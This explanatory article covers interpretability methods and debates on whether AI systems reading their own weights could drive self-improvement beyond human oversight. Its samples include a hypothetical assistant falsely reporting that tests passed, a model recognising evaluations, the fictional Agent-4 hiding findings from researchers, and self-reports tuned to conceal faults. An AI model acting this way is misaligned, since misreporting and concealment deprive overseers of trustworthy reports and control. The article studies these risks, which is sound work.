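# Interpretability Tools as Inputs to AI Systems Improving Their Own Designs

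## What interpretability tools do and how AI systems are improved

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure sets, rather than a programmer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability tools partly reveal what a network has learned by measuring the numbers inside it as it runs, and sometimes by changing them. Many of the researchers who build these tools want them for safety, since a network's outputs can look acceptable while something objectionable goes on inside. The tools can also help make better networks, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work.

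### Weights, activations and training

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Its weights set how strongly its simulated neurons affect one another, and they normally stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the values the neurons take while the model processes an input, so they change with every word. A guide to interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes modern models as having millions of neurons and trillions of weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model and record every activation, but working out what the numbers represent is hard.

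Training sets the weights. A network starts from random values and processes a batch of examples, and a formula, the loss, measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent shifts every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

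Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The procedure repeats over a very large number of batches. Nobody writes down a rule or a concept during training. If an internal representation of grammar or truth lowers the loss, the steps tend to produce one, in whatever form they happen to reach.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the examples are vast quantities of text, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the next fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through instruction tuning, which a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center describes as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. Post-training also uses reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's attempts and training makes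 the high-scoring kind more frequent. The grader's oversights matter because training reinforces whatever earned the score, whether or not the grader meant to reward it.

In a hypothetical case, a model working as a coding assistant runs a set of tests, two fail, and the model processes a log showing the failures. It then tells the user, "All the tests passed." The user cannot tell from that sentence alone whether the model never registered the failures or registered them but left them out of its report. Both errors would fit the Belfer Center glossary's definition of hallucination, which is plausible-sounding content that is incorrect or fabricated. But they need different fixes, and the evidence that would distinguish them is in the model's activations, which interpretability tools examine.

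### Probes, features and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher collects a few hundred statements, half of them true, runs the model on each and saves the activations. Suppose a toy network has three neurons, and its activations average (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) on true statements and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) on false ones. The difference between these averages, (0.6, 0, 0.3), is the probe's direction. The probe scores a new statement by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. True statements average 0.15 on this score and false ones 0.60, so the researcher might set the threshold halfway between, at 0.375. If the coding assistant then writes that all the tests passed, and its activations are (0.7, 0.1, 0.5), the score is 0.57 and the probe flags the statement.

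That is evidence that the failures did register, but it is weaker than it looks. Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe "a primitive lie detector" and points out that it is only as good as the examples used to build it. A model may represent one concept along several directions, and a researcher who sampled too few contexts will have found only some of them. A probe built on statements about geography might do badly on claims about software. Information can also be present in the activations without the model using it, and Barez and colleagues advise care in drawing conclusions from its presence alone. Researchers were already doing this kind of work on a large scale between 2016 and 2019, when they checked whether properties such as sentence length or syntactic category could be read from a network's layers.

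Researchers using a probe have to decide beforehand what to look for, and features offer a way around this. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. Researchers look for directions because single neurons turned out to be a poor guide to concepts. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a small code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". No neuron in this code has a meaning of its own. A network with tens of thousands of neurons can store millions of concepts by combining neurons in this way.

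The usual instrument for pulling such a code apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features out of a very long list. In its basic form it takes the activations *a* and computes a list of feature strengths *f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as *â* = *Df* + *c*. Training minimises

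|*a* − *â*|² + λ × (the sum of the strengths in *f*)

so that the squared error keeps the copy faithful while the λ penalty pushes most of the list to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Afterwards somebody has to label the features by examining the texts on which each is strongest, and since the list may run to millions, researchers commonly give that job to another language model. This is automated interpretability in its simplest form; the term also covers AI systems that run whole studies. For the false test report, the autoencoder might reduce the activations to a handful of features whose labels read "software tests", "reporting completion" and "contradicts an earlier record". The researcher never asked about contradiction, and there it is.

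By mid-2024 researchers had run sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights, and the results disappointed many of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and reported different features, and a feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection. A label is therefore a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. Barez and colleagues list technical failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

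Steering, unlike the other tools, changes the model's activations during a run. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction, and the model continues computing from the altered values. In the toy network, subtracting (0.56, 0, 0.28) from the assistant's activations gives (0.14, 0.1, 0.22), which lowers the falsehood score from 0.57 to 0.15, the average for true statements. If the model then reports the two failures, the researcher has learned that the direction influences the report, which the probe could not show. But the model might just as well keep claiming that all the tests passed, with the internal sign of falsehood now gone, so researchers have to test whether steering changes the behaviour as intended.

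The AI company Anthropic used probing and steering together on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model did suspiciously well in tests that tempted it to cheat, and the company wondered whether it had recognised them as tests. Its researchers built a probe for that recognition, and the probe indicated that the model recognised a test between 8 and 17% of the time. They then suppressed the concept of being tested to see what the model would do without it.

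### Four routes to a better model

If the developer of the coding assistant wants a model that reports its test results correctly, interpretability could help in four ways.

Interpretability can help locate a fault in the data or the training process. The developer runs a probe that detects falsehoods over thousands of past reports, collects the ones it flags, and looks for what they have in common. Methods of training-data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, can narrow the search further. The cause might be an automatic grader that rewarded cheerful reports without opening the log. The developer then fixes the grader and trains again, so interpretability has supplied only the diagnosis. Sometimes a developer can find the fault without looking inside the model. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a routine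 upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's model, which tried one environment setting after another until it isolated the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while the company would have expected two to three days of work.

The developer can also edit a capability in the finished model. Steering changes the model only while someone is applying it, but changes to the weights last. Barez and colleagues survey methods for changing the weights to erase a concept or replace a stored fact. Because concepts overlap, editing one can damage others. Astral Codex Ten's rough guess is that by the time an edit has cut a model's use of a concept by 90%, this damage has probably made the model useless for the job at hand.

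A more ambitious use of interpretability tools is to choose what a model learns during training. Each training example changes the model's weights, and if developers can tell which features that change would strengthen, they can keep the example, drop it, or cancel part of its effect. For example, a batch that teaches good debugging might also strengthen a feature for claiming success, and developers would want to keep the first effect and cancel the second. This approach depends on accurate feature labels, because a labeling error would lead to the wrong changes to the weights.

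Finally, interpretability can inform the design of a successor. Researchers who work out how a network performs a task, or why it fails, may get an idea for a different architecture, training method or mix of data. For example, if information about the failures in the log fades from the assistant's activations over a long session, the next model might need a different way to retain it. A successor can also be designed to be easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe methods that train a network with most of its weights or features at zero, so that fewer parts are involved in each computation. Because a design idea can shape every later generation, this route matters most in discussions of self-improvement. It also requires the deepest understanding of the model, well beyond what a probe that separates true statements from false ones provides.

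### Who uses the tools, and on what

"AI systems using interpretability" can refer to quite different arrangements. In the most familiar one, a researcher picks the layer, trains the probe and interprets the score of 0.57, perhaps with an AI model writing the code.

An interpretability agent takes over those choices. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action and observes the result until it meets a stopping condition. The prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent are its scaffold. Given access to the coding assistant's weights and a question such as "why does it misreport test results?", an interpretability agent would choose the experiments, run them and write up a finding. The person must then decide how much of the finding to check. The agent and the model under study are different systems here, possibly from different developers.

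The arrangement that most resembles self-improvement is an AI system applying interpretability tools to a copy of itself. What it finds in the copy's weights also holds for its own, since the two sets are identical. The activations, though, come from whatever text the copy was processing, and the system reads them from a file, as an outside researcher would. Editing the copy leaves the system itself unchanged and produces a new model, and some person or system has to decide whether to put that model into service. A risk specific to this arrangement is that the system may share the copy's faults, so a model that habitually makes false reports of success might falsely report that it had fixed the habit. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability and models that interpret themselves as separate research orientations. Introspection is narrower than either, because the model reports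 on its own internal states by using those states, without an outside instrument. Researchers have begun to test how far current models can do this.

Who uses interpretability tools and who approves the resulting changes are separate questions. An agent could study a copy of itself under strict human review, or a person could install an automatic probe-based filter and never look at it again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts improvement methods by the role people play in validation. In the first category, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal judges changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no review. Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the second category.

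### AI systems that build AI systems

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do work that goes into building AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains why it could be self-reinforcing. When AI systems get better at research, they can help to build stronger systems, which are then better at research themselves. The institute uses the term recursive self-improvement only for full automation, with no human intervention, and Anthropic similarly uses it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Most uses of the term share the idea that AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work.

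Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard such as a set of tests, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. They note that the scaffold is the part of itself an agent can most concretely rewrite, because anyone can inspect and edit it. A scaffold consists of prompts and code, so an agent can read and improve it without knowing anything about its own activations. A system would need interpretability tools to understand what it is changing when it modifies its weights.

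So far, AI has automated carrying out research more than directing it. The AI Security Institute reports that AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports a later company estimate. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the share had been under 1% in February, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute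 to the British prime minister, and added that much of the letter's data comes from the developers' own assessments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" in September that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The effect on the pace of progress is less certain, although Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI's growing part in research could account for about 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

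Interpretability research is a kind of AI R&D, and AI systems are beginning to do it as well as benefit from it. When the probe flags the false test report, the person supervising the coding assistant gets a warning. The developer also gets a way to train a more dependable assistant, which can then take on more of the work of building the next model. Meanwhile, the need for warnings grows. The AI Security Institute cautions that faster progress could outrun people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, and that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI systems do more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) asks whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and warns that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not capture the answer. For interpretability, the narrower question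 is whether research done cheaply and in quantity by AI systems would speed up their own improvement more than it would help people find out what the systems are doing and correct it.

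## The case that a system able to read itself could rewrite itself

Some writers on AI safety think automated interpretability would speed up self-improvement far more than it would help oversight. Nobody can read a neural network the way a programmer reads a program, so developers improve one mainly by training it further or training a new one, and both are expensive. An AI system that worked out what its own weights do could, in principle, rewrite its abilities as ordinary code and then improve that code by reasoning about it. No existing system has done this, and any of several steps in the argument could fail.

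### From source code to weights

The idea of a machine that improves its own design is older than today's networks. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) repeated the prediction and added that designing the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later coined the term "seed AI" for a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, according to the *Seed AI* entry on the forum LessWrong.

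A seed AI could read what it was changing, but a language model has no equivalent text. Its source code is a fairly short program that multiplies inputs by weights. Rewriting that program might make the model run faster, but the model's knowledge and skills are in the weights, which developers produced by training, without the understanding that Good thought necessary. An agent can edit its scaffold, but this doesn't change the weights. Interpretability could revive the seed AI idea by making the weights readable.

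### Turning a network into code

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a LessWrong post from 2023, sets out how this might happen. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The author had taken down an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give somebody the idea. An expanded version went up once OpenAI had used one of its language models, GPT-4, to explain individual neurons in an older one, GPT-2. The argument has four steps:

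1. An AI system that already outperforms people in most fields becomes good at interpretability and works out how its own network produces its abilities.
2. It writes down the algorithms it has found.
3. It replaces parts of its network with explicit code that does the same job. Other parts can remain a network.
4. It improves the code by reasoning about it, with no expensive training run. The improved system is better at improving code, so the cycle repeats.

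The author writes that the system would need only "its weights, pen and paper". Many people doubt that AI could improve very suddenly, because each generation needs a costly training run and the returns to extra data and computing power may be shrinking. Step 4 would avoid both limits. It would also remove a reason for an AI system to hold back. A system with goals of its own might avoid training a successor, since the successor could turn out to have different goals, but it could edit its own code more precisely.

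The author expects the result to kill everyone. Developers would have used training to bring the system's goals roughly into line with their own, and the author doubts that this alignment would survive a large jump in ability. The system might begin rewriting itself in good faith because nobody had taught it that doing so was dangerous.

The author, who disclaims expertise in neural networks, lists eight assumptions. Three are about the code: that a network's abilities can be turned into algorithms at all, that algorithms are easier to reason about than weights, and that the extracted code would run efficiently on near-future hardware. The author calls the hardware assumption "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", because today's chips are already very good at the matrix multiplications that make up networks. Two more are about the room for improvement: that intelligence can rise far above what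 deep learning can reach, and that each round of improvement leads to further improvement greater than itself. The last three are about safety: that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does, that fully understanding one system may not show anyone how to align it, and that powerful systems will become widespread before people have solved either interpretability or alignment.

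### Reasons to expect better code

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a company called OpenBrain, describes the same process in more detail. In the story, one of the company's AI systems, Agent-3, cannot work out a network's circuits (the groups of weights that together do a particular job). Its successor, Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at about 60 times human speed, does so in November 2027. It simplifies its own circuits and rewrites many of its weights as long but readable code. The result, Agent-5, is part network and part conventional program. In AI research, a single copy of Agent-5 exceeds the best human genius by twice as much as that genius exceeds a typical OpenBrain scientist.

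AI 2027 acknowledges that this stage of the story is guesswork, but it suggests how the work might proceed. Agent-4 starts by running huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and building theories of how networks learn. It uses the theories to find efficient algorithms for tasks such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2 does. Then it looks for the techniques that still work on larger models, and finally applies them to itself. AI 2027 suggests that a system in Agent-4's position would choose this research because it takes a lot of thought but relatively little computing power, and Agent-4 has labour to spare. In the story, people also have trouble following the work, which helps Agent-4 hide what it is doing.

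The argument for expecting a large gain in ability is that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though a quite different design would work better. Evolution has the same limitation, and the human eye is an example of a flawed design that it has kept. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* gives the example of bones. Steel bones would be much better, but evolution had no series of small, useful changes that would lead to them. Someone who understood the design could make the whole change at once.

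Networks also tend to learn many narrow rules of thumb where one general method would do. They are worse than calculators at arithmetic, and calling a calculator as an outside tool takes extra time. With good enough interpretability, a developer could build exact arithmetic into the model. The 2023 author cites a very small-scale example in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. They then worked out the network's method, which was far from the most efficient one. The author estimates that three lines of low-level code could do the same job faster and more precisely.

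Modular addition is about the most favourable case for the argument, because the task follows an exact rule that programmers already knew how to write. Reading the network showed which computation to replace, but the replacement came from existing knowledge. For the cycle in step 4 to go far, an AI system would have to find good algorithms for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as judging whether a proof strategy is promising.

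### Whether a network can hold a model of itself

One commenter doubted that a network could complete even step 1. Because concepts share neurons, a network behaves somewhat like a larger one squeezed into a smaller space. To understand itself, the network would have to represent that larger network, which would take an even bigger one. That bigger network would have more to understand, and so on without end.

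This is a good reason to think that no network could hold a complete model of itself in its activations. But the weights are also stored in a file. A system could read the file one part at a time, use separate programs to measure things, and keep its notes outside the network. Engineers maintain software that none of them could recite in full in much the same way. Another commenter observed that most alignment researchers who talk about AI interpreting itself have outside tools in mind, and expected developers to provide such tools if the tools made AI systems more capable. The author replied that researchers have already found parts of networks that do identifiable jobs, so the work could go piece by piece. Step 3 does not require a full understanding either, since a system could move its arithmetic into code and leave its literary style alone.

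Replacing only part of the network is also difficult, because to do it safely the system has to know everything the rest of the network uses that part for. Editing a single concept can cause damage, which suggests that the parts depend heavily on one another. The system could test the altered network on many tasks to look for damage, but that takes computing power as well as thought. The network's size therefore makes self-rewriting slower and more piecemeal but doesn't rule it out.

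### How much of a model is algorithm

A more serious objection is that much of what a model contains is stored knowledge that no short rule can produce, such as the name of Burkina Faso's capital. Code that answered every factual question a model can answer would need an enormous table, and moving the facts from weights into that table would not make the system more intelligent.

The same may be true of skills that look more like reasoning. One commenter on the 2023 post, who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades, gave the example of planning. A person solving a new problem probably searches through possible moves, and the search could be a short piece of code. But it works well only because large networks with a great deal of experience estimate which moves are relevant and likely to succeed. The commenter doubted that an algorithm could produce those estimates with much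 less computation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that chess and arithmetic are hard for people but easy for conventional programs, while the reverse is true of vision and walking. On this view arithmetic is a misleading example, because few mental abilities resemble it.

The author replies that people have barely explored the alternatives, and asks for a single non-trivial algorithm that works best inside a network. But the argument needs a great many algorithms that work better outside one, so the burden of proof is on the author. The author concedes that nothing hard-coded comes close even to GPT-2, a weak model by current standards. This counts against the argument but does not settle the matter, because the people who tried to write intelligent programs by hand had no trained network to copy from. The author also points out that any network is a mathematical function that somebody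 could write out. This is true, but the formula would contain as many numbers as the network has weights and would be no easier to improve.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the convertible share. Suppose a system can move a fraction *f* of its computation into code that runs *s* times as fast. The whole system then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the code is a thousand times faster than the part it replaced, the whole system becomes only about 1.1 times as fast when *f* is 10%, and almost ten times as fast when *f* is 90%. The commenter and the author disagree mainly about *f*, and nobody has measured it for a large model. A model that never made a mistake in a calculation or lost its place in a long plan might also be much more useful without being any faster.

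Once a skill is converted to ordinary code, gradient descent can no longer adjust it as new examples arrive, as it could in a network. The commenter pointed out that arithmetic needs no further learning because people know exactly how it works, whereas solving new problems keeps benefiting from experience. The author answered that the post was about replacing what a network has learned, and that better ways of learning may exist too. A mixed system could keep a network for the parts that are still learning, but those parts would need the expensive training that step 4 is supposed to avoid.

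### Whether the gains would continue

The author is right to doubt the hardware assumption. The chips that run AI models do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and a neural network keeps them busy. Explicit code often has to finish one operation before it can choose the next, so much of the chip sits idle. If the code needed a hundred times fewer operations but the chip performed them a thousand times more slowly, the system would be ten times slower. An AI system might avoid this by writing code that suits the chips, or by designing chips that suit the code. But making new chips takes factories and time, and the argument was supposed to show how a system could improve without new chips.

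Even efficient code would not be enough for the cycle to take off. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases *k* further neutrons on average. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, yet its output doubled every two minutes. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the first rewrite makes a system 10% better and *k* is 0.5, the gains, as percentages of the original system, are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20%. With *k* at 0.9 the total approaches 100%, and it has no ceiling only if *k* stays at 1 or above.

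Some of the gains from converting a network to code look like one-time gains. Moving arithmetic from weights to code, for example, removes a waste that can't be removed again. After that, the system needs new ideas, which may get harder to find. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which an investment of work *w* returns only log(*w*). With *w* at 1,000, the return is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, where it stays. He also argues the other side, that people have made scientific progress so far without being able to enlarge their brains or improve the algorithms their neurons run, while an AI system could do both to itself. He thinks people know too little about how hard it is to improve intelligence to calculate *k*, and this remains the main gap in step 4.

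The claim that the system would need only pen and paper also leaves out testing. A program can look correct and still fail on cases its author never considered, so a rewritten part of a mind would need checking on a wide range of tasks. In the fictional *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers work on AI, but a shortage of computing power for experiments holds progress to about 50 times its normal rate. The interpretability programme in that scenario also begins with experiments. The commenter who raised the stored-knowledge objection concluded that the author had found one more route to self-improvement, and that "suicide" overstated its importance. That judgement seems fair, though it would need revising if researchers showed that a large part of a capable model could be rewritten as short, fast code.

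### Self-repair without conversion

A system could benefit from reading itself without being converted into code. Hyper-introspection, a term from 2025, means a model's ability to examine its own workings well enough to trace its behaviour to causes and recommend changes. It has three components, which the coding assistant that misreports its tests can illustrate. The first is low-level access, through tools that let the model query its own weights, activations and gradients. The second is diagnosis. If asked why it reported that all the tests had passed, the assistant would find the weights most responsible and work out whether the habit came from pretraining or from a careless grader. The third is proposing a change, such as weakening the link between finishing a task and claiming success, and the assistant might also make the change itself.

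Unlike introspection, hyper-introspection relies on instruments. The term also covers a group of tools and other models that examine a network and act on what they find.

Overseers would want the second component, since a model that could explain its false reports accurately would be easier to supervise. But the term comes with a warning that the other uses would matter more. A model that can find the causes of its mistakes can fix them, which makes it more capable with or without supervision. It would also keep an up-to-date picture of its own failures, and if its goals and self-knowledge developed in the same training process, it might revise that picture to serve its goals. If developers then trained the model to give reassuring self-reports, training would favour reports that hid problems. Once models became much faster or more intelligent than people, nobody would be able to check the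 reports properly.

The warning includes two concessions. Hyper-introspection could plausibly help people monitor systems of roughly human ability, and might even reduce risks in the short term, and the ability to inspect oneself does not automatically lead to editing oneself. The proposed link is that the same companies are building both abilities, but there is no figure for how much the danger would rise. The argument also relies heavily on the premise that nobody has a workable plan for aligning systems more intelligent than people, so its recommendation is to avoid building them. Anyone who expects companies to build them anyway still has to decide whether a system that can explain itself, perhaps dishonestly, is safer than one that cannot.

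*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* also doubts that understanding would help people much. One commenter suggested that interpretability could detect undesirable goals as they formed. The author welcomed tools that detect deceit but expected a network's goals to be spread through its behaviour and not stated anywhere in its weights. Another commenter argued that a well-aligned system would take care to preserve its aims when it rewrote itself, so rewriting would be dangerous only if the system was already misaligned. That argument depends on how reliably training aligns systems, and the author thinks it is unreliable.

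In the second ending of *AI 2027*, people benefit from the same discoveries. Human researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 and question each about its interpretability work. The copies claim that the methods are too complicated to explain, then contradict each other on the details. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has hidden the results, which turn out to be "complicated but not completely beyond human understanding". Fiction cannot show that real discoveries would be this accessible, but the two endings illustrate that the same knowledge could help either side, depending on whether people get it while they can still act on it.

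### Limits on publication and on self-examination

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that interpretability research may become dangerous to publish if it succeeds. He supports the research and wants the field to grow. In 2023 he guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI capabilities. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find major capability improvements first, and would need to start working privately before it found them. He proposed a network of researchers at different organisations who would share results freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research. He also thought that people working directly on capabilities should stop publishing long before interpretability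 researchers did.

Soares's proposal would make it harder for developers to build stronger models from other people's findings, but it would do little about a system that could make its own findings by reading its weights, without relying on published research. If the network included researchers at AI companies, it would also depend on those companies' restraint, because the researchers would work alongside the people most able to use their insights.

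The 2023 author would go further and bar developers from letting an AI system look at its own weights. A commenter asked whether a system could get around the rule by training a "twin" of itself on other hardware. Someone else pointed out that a separately trained twin would have different weights, and so would tell the system less about itself. The author replied that the rule should cover any copy. The author also wants to stop intelligent machines from automating interpretability, though narrow tools would be acceptable, and to keep interpretability out of capability work until people understand what they are doing. These restrictions were for a later stage. In 2023 the author still thought that automating interpretability was good, and hoped for a "sweet spot" where the tools could reveal deceit but not help a system rewrite itself.

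A ban would hamper oversight. Without language models, labelling a million features at one minute each would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI is already ahead of efforts to interpret it and is advancing very quickly, so interpretability must move fast. Losing AI labour would leave interpretability further behind. Anthropic has also argued that methods for monitoring AI systems and shaping their behaviour will matter much more if those systems become able to build their own successors. A ban would therefore do the most harm to oversight at that stage.

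Developers would also have to decide what counts as the system itself. A company's models often share training data and architecture, and one version may start from the weights of the last, so an AI system that studied an earlier version would probably learn something about its own network. A rule that covered only exact copies would be easy to evade, but one that covered every close relative would stop a company from using its best model to inspect its other models. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because reading a file of weights leaves little trace and developers who ignored the rule could gain an advantage.

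A narrower restriction would let AI systems examine weights but require people to review any change before it took effect. One commenter favoured something close to this, arguing that interpretability brings its intended benefits when people use it to stay involved. The author accepted that involvement helps but thought that a system rewriting its own algorithms could improve too quickly for people to keep up. That depends on step 4. Each replacement would need testing, which is a reason to expect that people would have some time to review it.

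## The case for designing models deliberately with interpretability

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes a hypothetical AI system that reads its own network and replaces parts of it with code. Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, would instead keep the network, continue training it by gradient descent, and use interpretability to choose what it learns from each example. He lays out this approach, which he calls intentional design, in Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He expects it to make models more capable and easier to align, because both depend on controlling what training puts into a network. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so McGrath has a commercial interest in the argument.

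### Correcting a model while it trains

McGrath borrows a distinction from control theory. An open-loop system follows its settings without checking the result, like a toaster on a timer. A closed-loop system measures the result and corrects itself, like a thermostat. He thinks training is mostly open-loop. Developers choose the data and rewards, train the model, test it, change something and train again. They can predict fairly well how the loss will fall as a run gets larger, but they learn about particular behaviours only by testing for them after training.

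In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho gives an example. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt "off", but the problem became clear only when users complained. Ho thinks better tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' impression to a specific change inside the model before the release.

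A closed loop needs a way to measure and a way to correct. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath describes interpretability as the measuring instrument. The correction would come from training methods that let a developer accept part of what an example teaches and reject the rest.

McGrath expects safety and capability to improve together because all training data carries signals that nobody chose, such as concepts that happen to occur together. A model learns these along with the intended lesson. Some make it less capable, and others could make it dangerous. He cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations. Developers now try to drown out accidental signals with large and varied datasets, which is expensive and works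 only for the signals they anticipate.

### Splitting an update into concepts

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training combines both lessons in one change to the weights, so the developer has to take both or neither.

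To find out what the change contains, Goodfire looks at the activations. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works backwards from the loss through the layers. Along the way it produces a gradient for the activations as well as for the weights. A sparse autoencoder supplies labelled directions in the same space, so Goodfire can compare the gradient with each of them. For feature *i* in a text of *T* fragments, the score is

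*s*ᵢ = (1/*T*) × Σₜ *f*ᵢ(*t*) × (*d*ᵢ · *g*(*t*))

Here *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the feature's activation at fragment *t*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient at that fragment. The dot is the inner product, which the falsehood probe also used. Dividing the sum by *T* averages over the text. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative score means training on this text pushes the feature up.

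In an invented example of the calculation, a network has three neurons and a text has two fragments, a pirate word and the answer to a sum. The direction for arithmetic is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for pirate speech is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (−0.1, −0.6, −0.8) at the pirate word and (−0.5, 0, −0.1) at the answer. The arithmetic feature has an activation of 0 at the pirate word and 3 at the answer, and the pirate feature has an activation of 2 at the pirate word and 1 at the answer.

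| Feature | At the pirate word | At the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 × −0.1 = 0 | 3 × −0.5 = −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Pirate speech | 2 × −1.0 = −2.0 | 1 × −0.08 = −0.08 | −1.04 |

Training on this text would therefore strengthen pirate speech more than arithmetic. In Goodfire's example, it would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

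A feature that is inactive throughout a text scores zero however steep the gradient along it, so the method could miss a concept that the text introduces for the first time. The score also measures pressure on the activations during one text, whereas training has its lasting effect on the weights, which changes how the model handles every other text. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

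### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The obvious next step is to remove the pirate part of the gradient by replacing *g* with *g* − (*g* · *d*)*d*, where *d* is the pirate direction. In the invented example, this changes the gradient at the pirate word from (−0.1, −0.6, −0.8) to (−0.1, 0, 0), leaving only the small arithmetic part.

McGrath says that this works very poorly. Because the text still contains pirate words, the model can still lower its loss by predicting them. Backpropagation starts at the output, so by the time it reaches the edited point, the later layers have already received the full gradient and can learn pirate speech on their own. The earlier layers might also learn to represent it along a different direction. The model would then talk like a pirate without activating the original pirate feature. McGrath's rule is not to fight backpropagation. Blocking one route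 to an unwanted behaviour leaves others open, so a method should ensure that learning the behaviour no longer lowers the loss.

Inoculation prompting follows this rule. The developer adds an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" to the training texts and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the pirate talk in those texts, training puts little pressure on the model to talk like a pirate in general. The method is easier to use than methods that alter activations because it changes only the prompt, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

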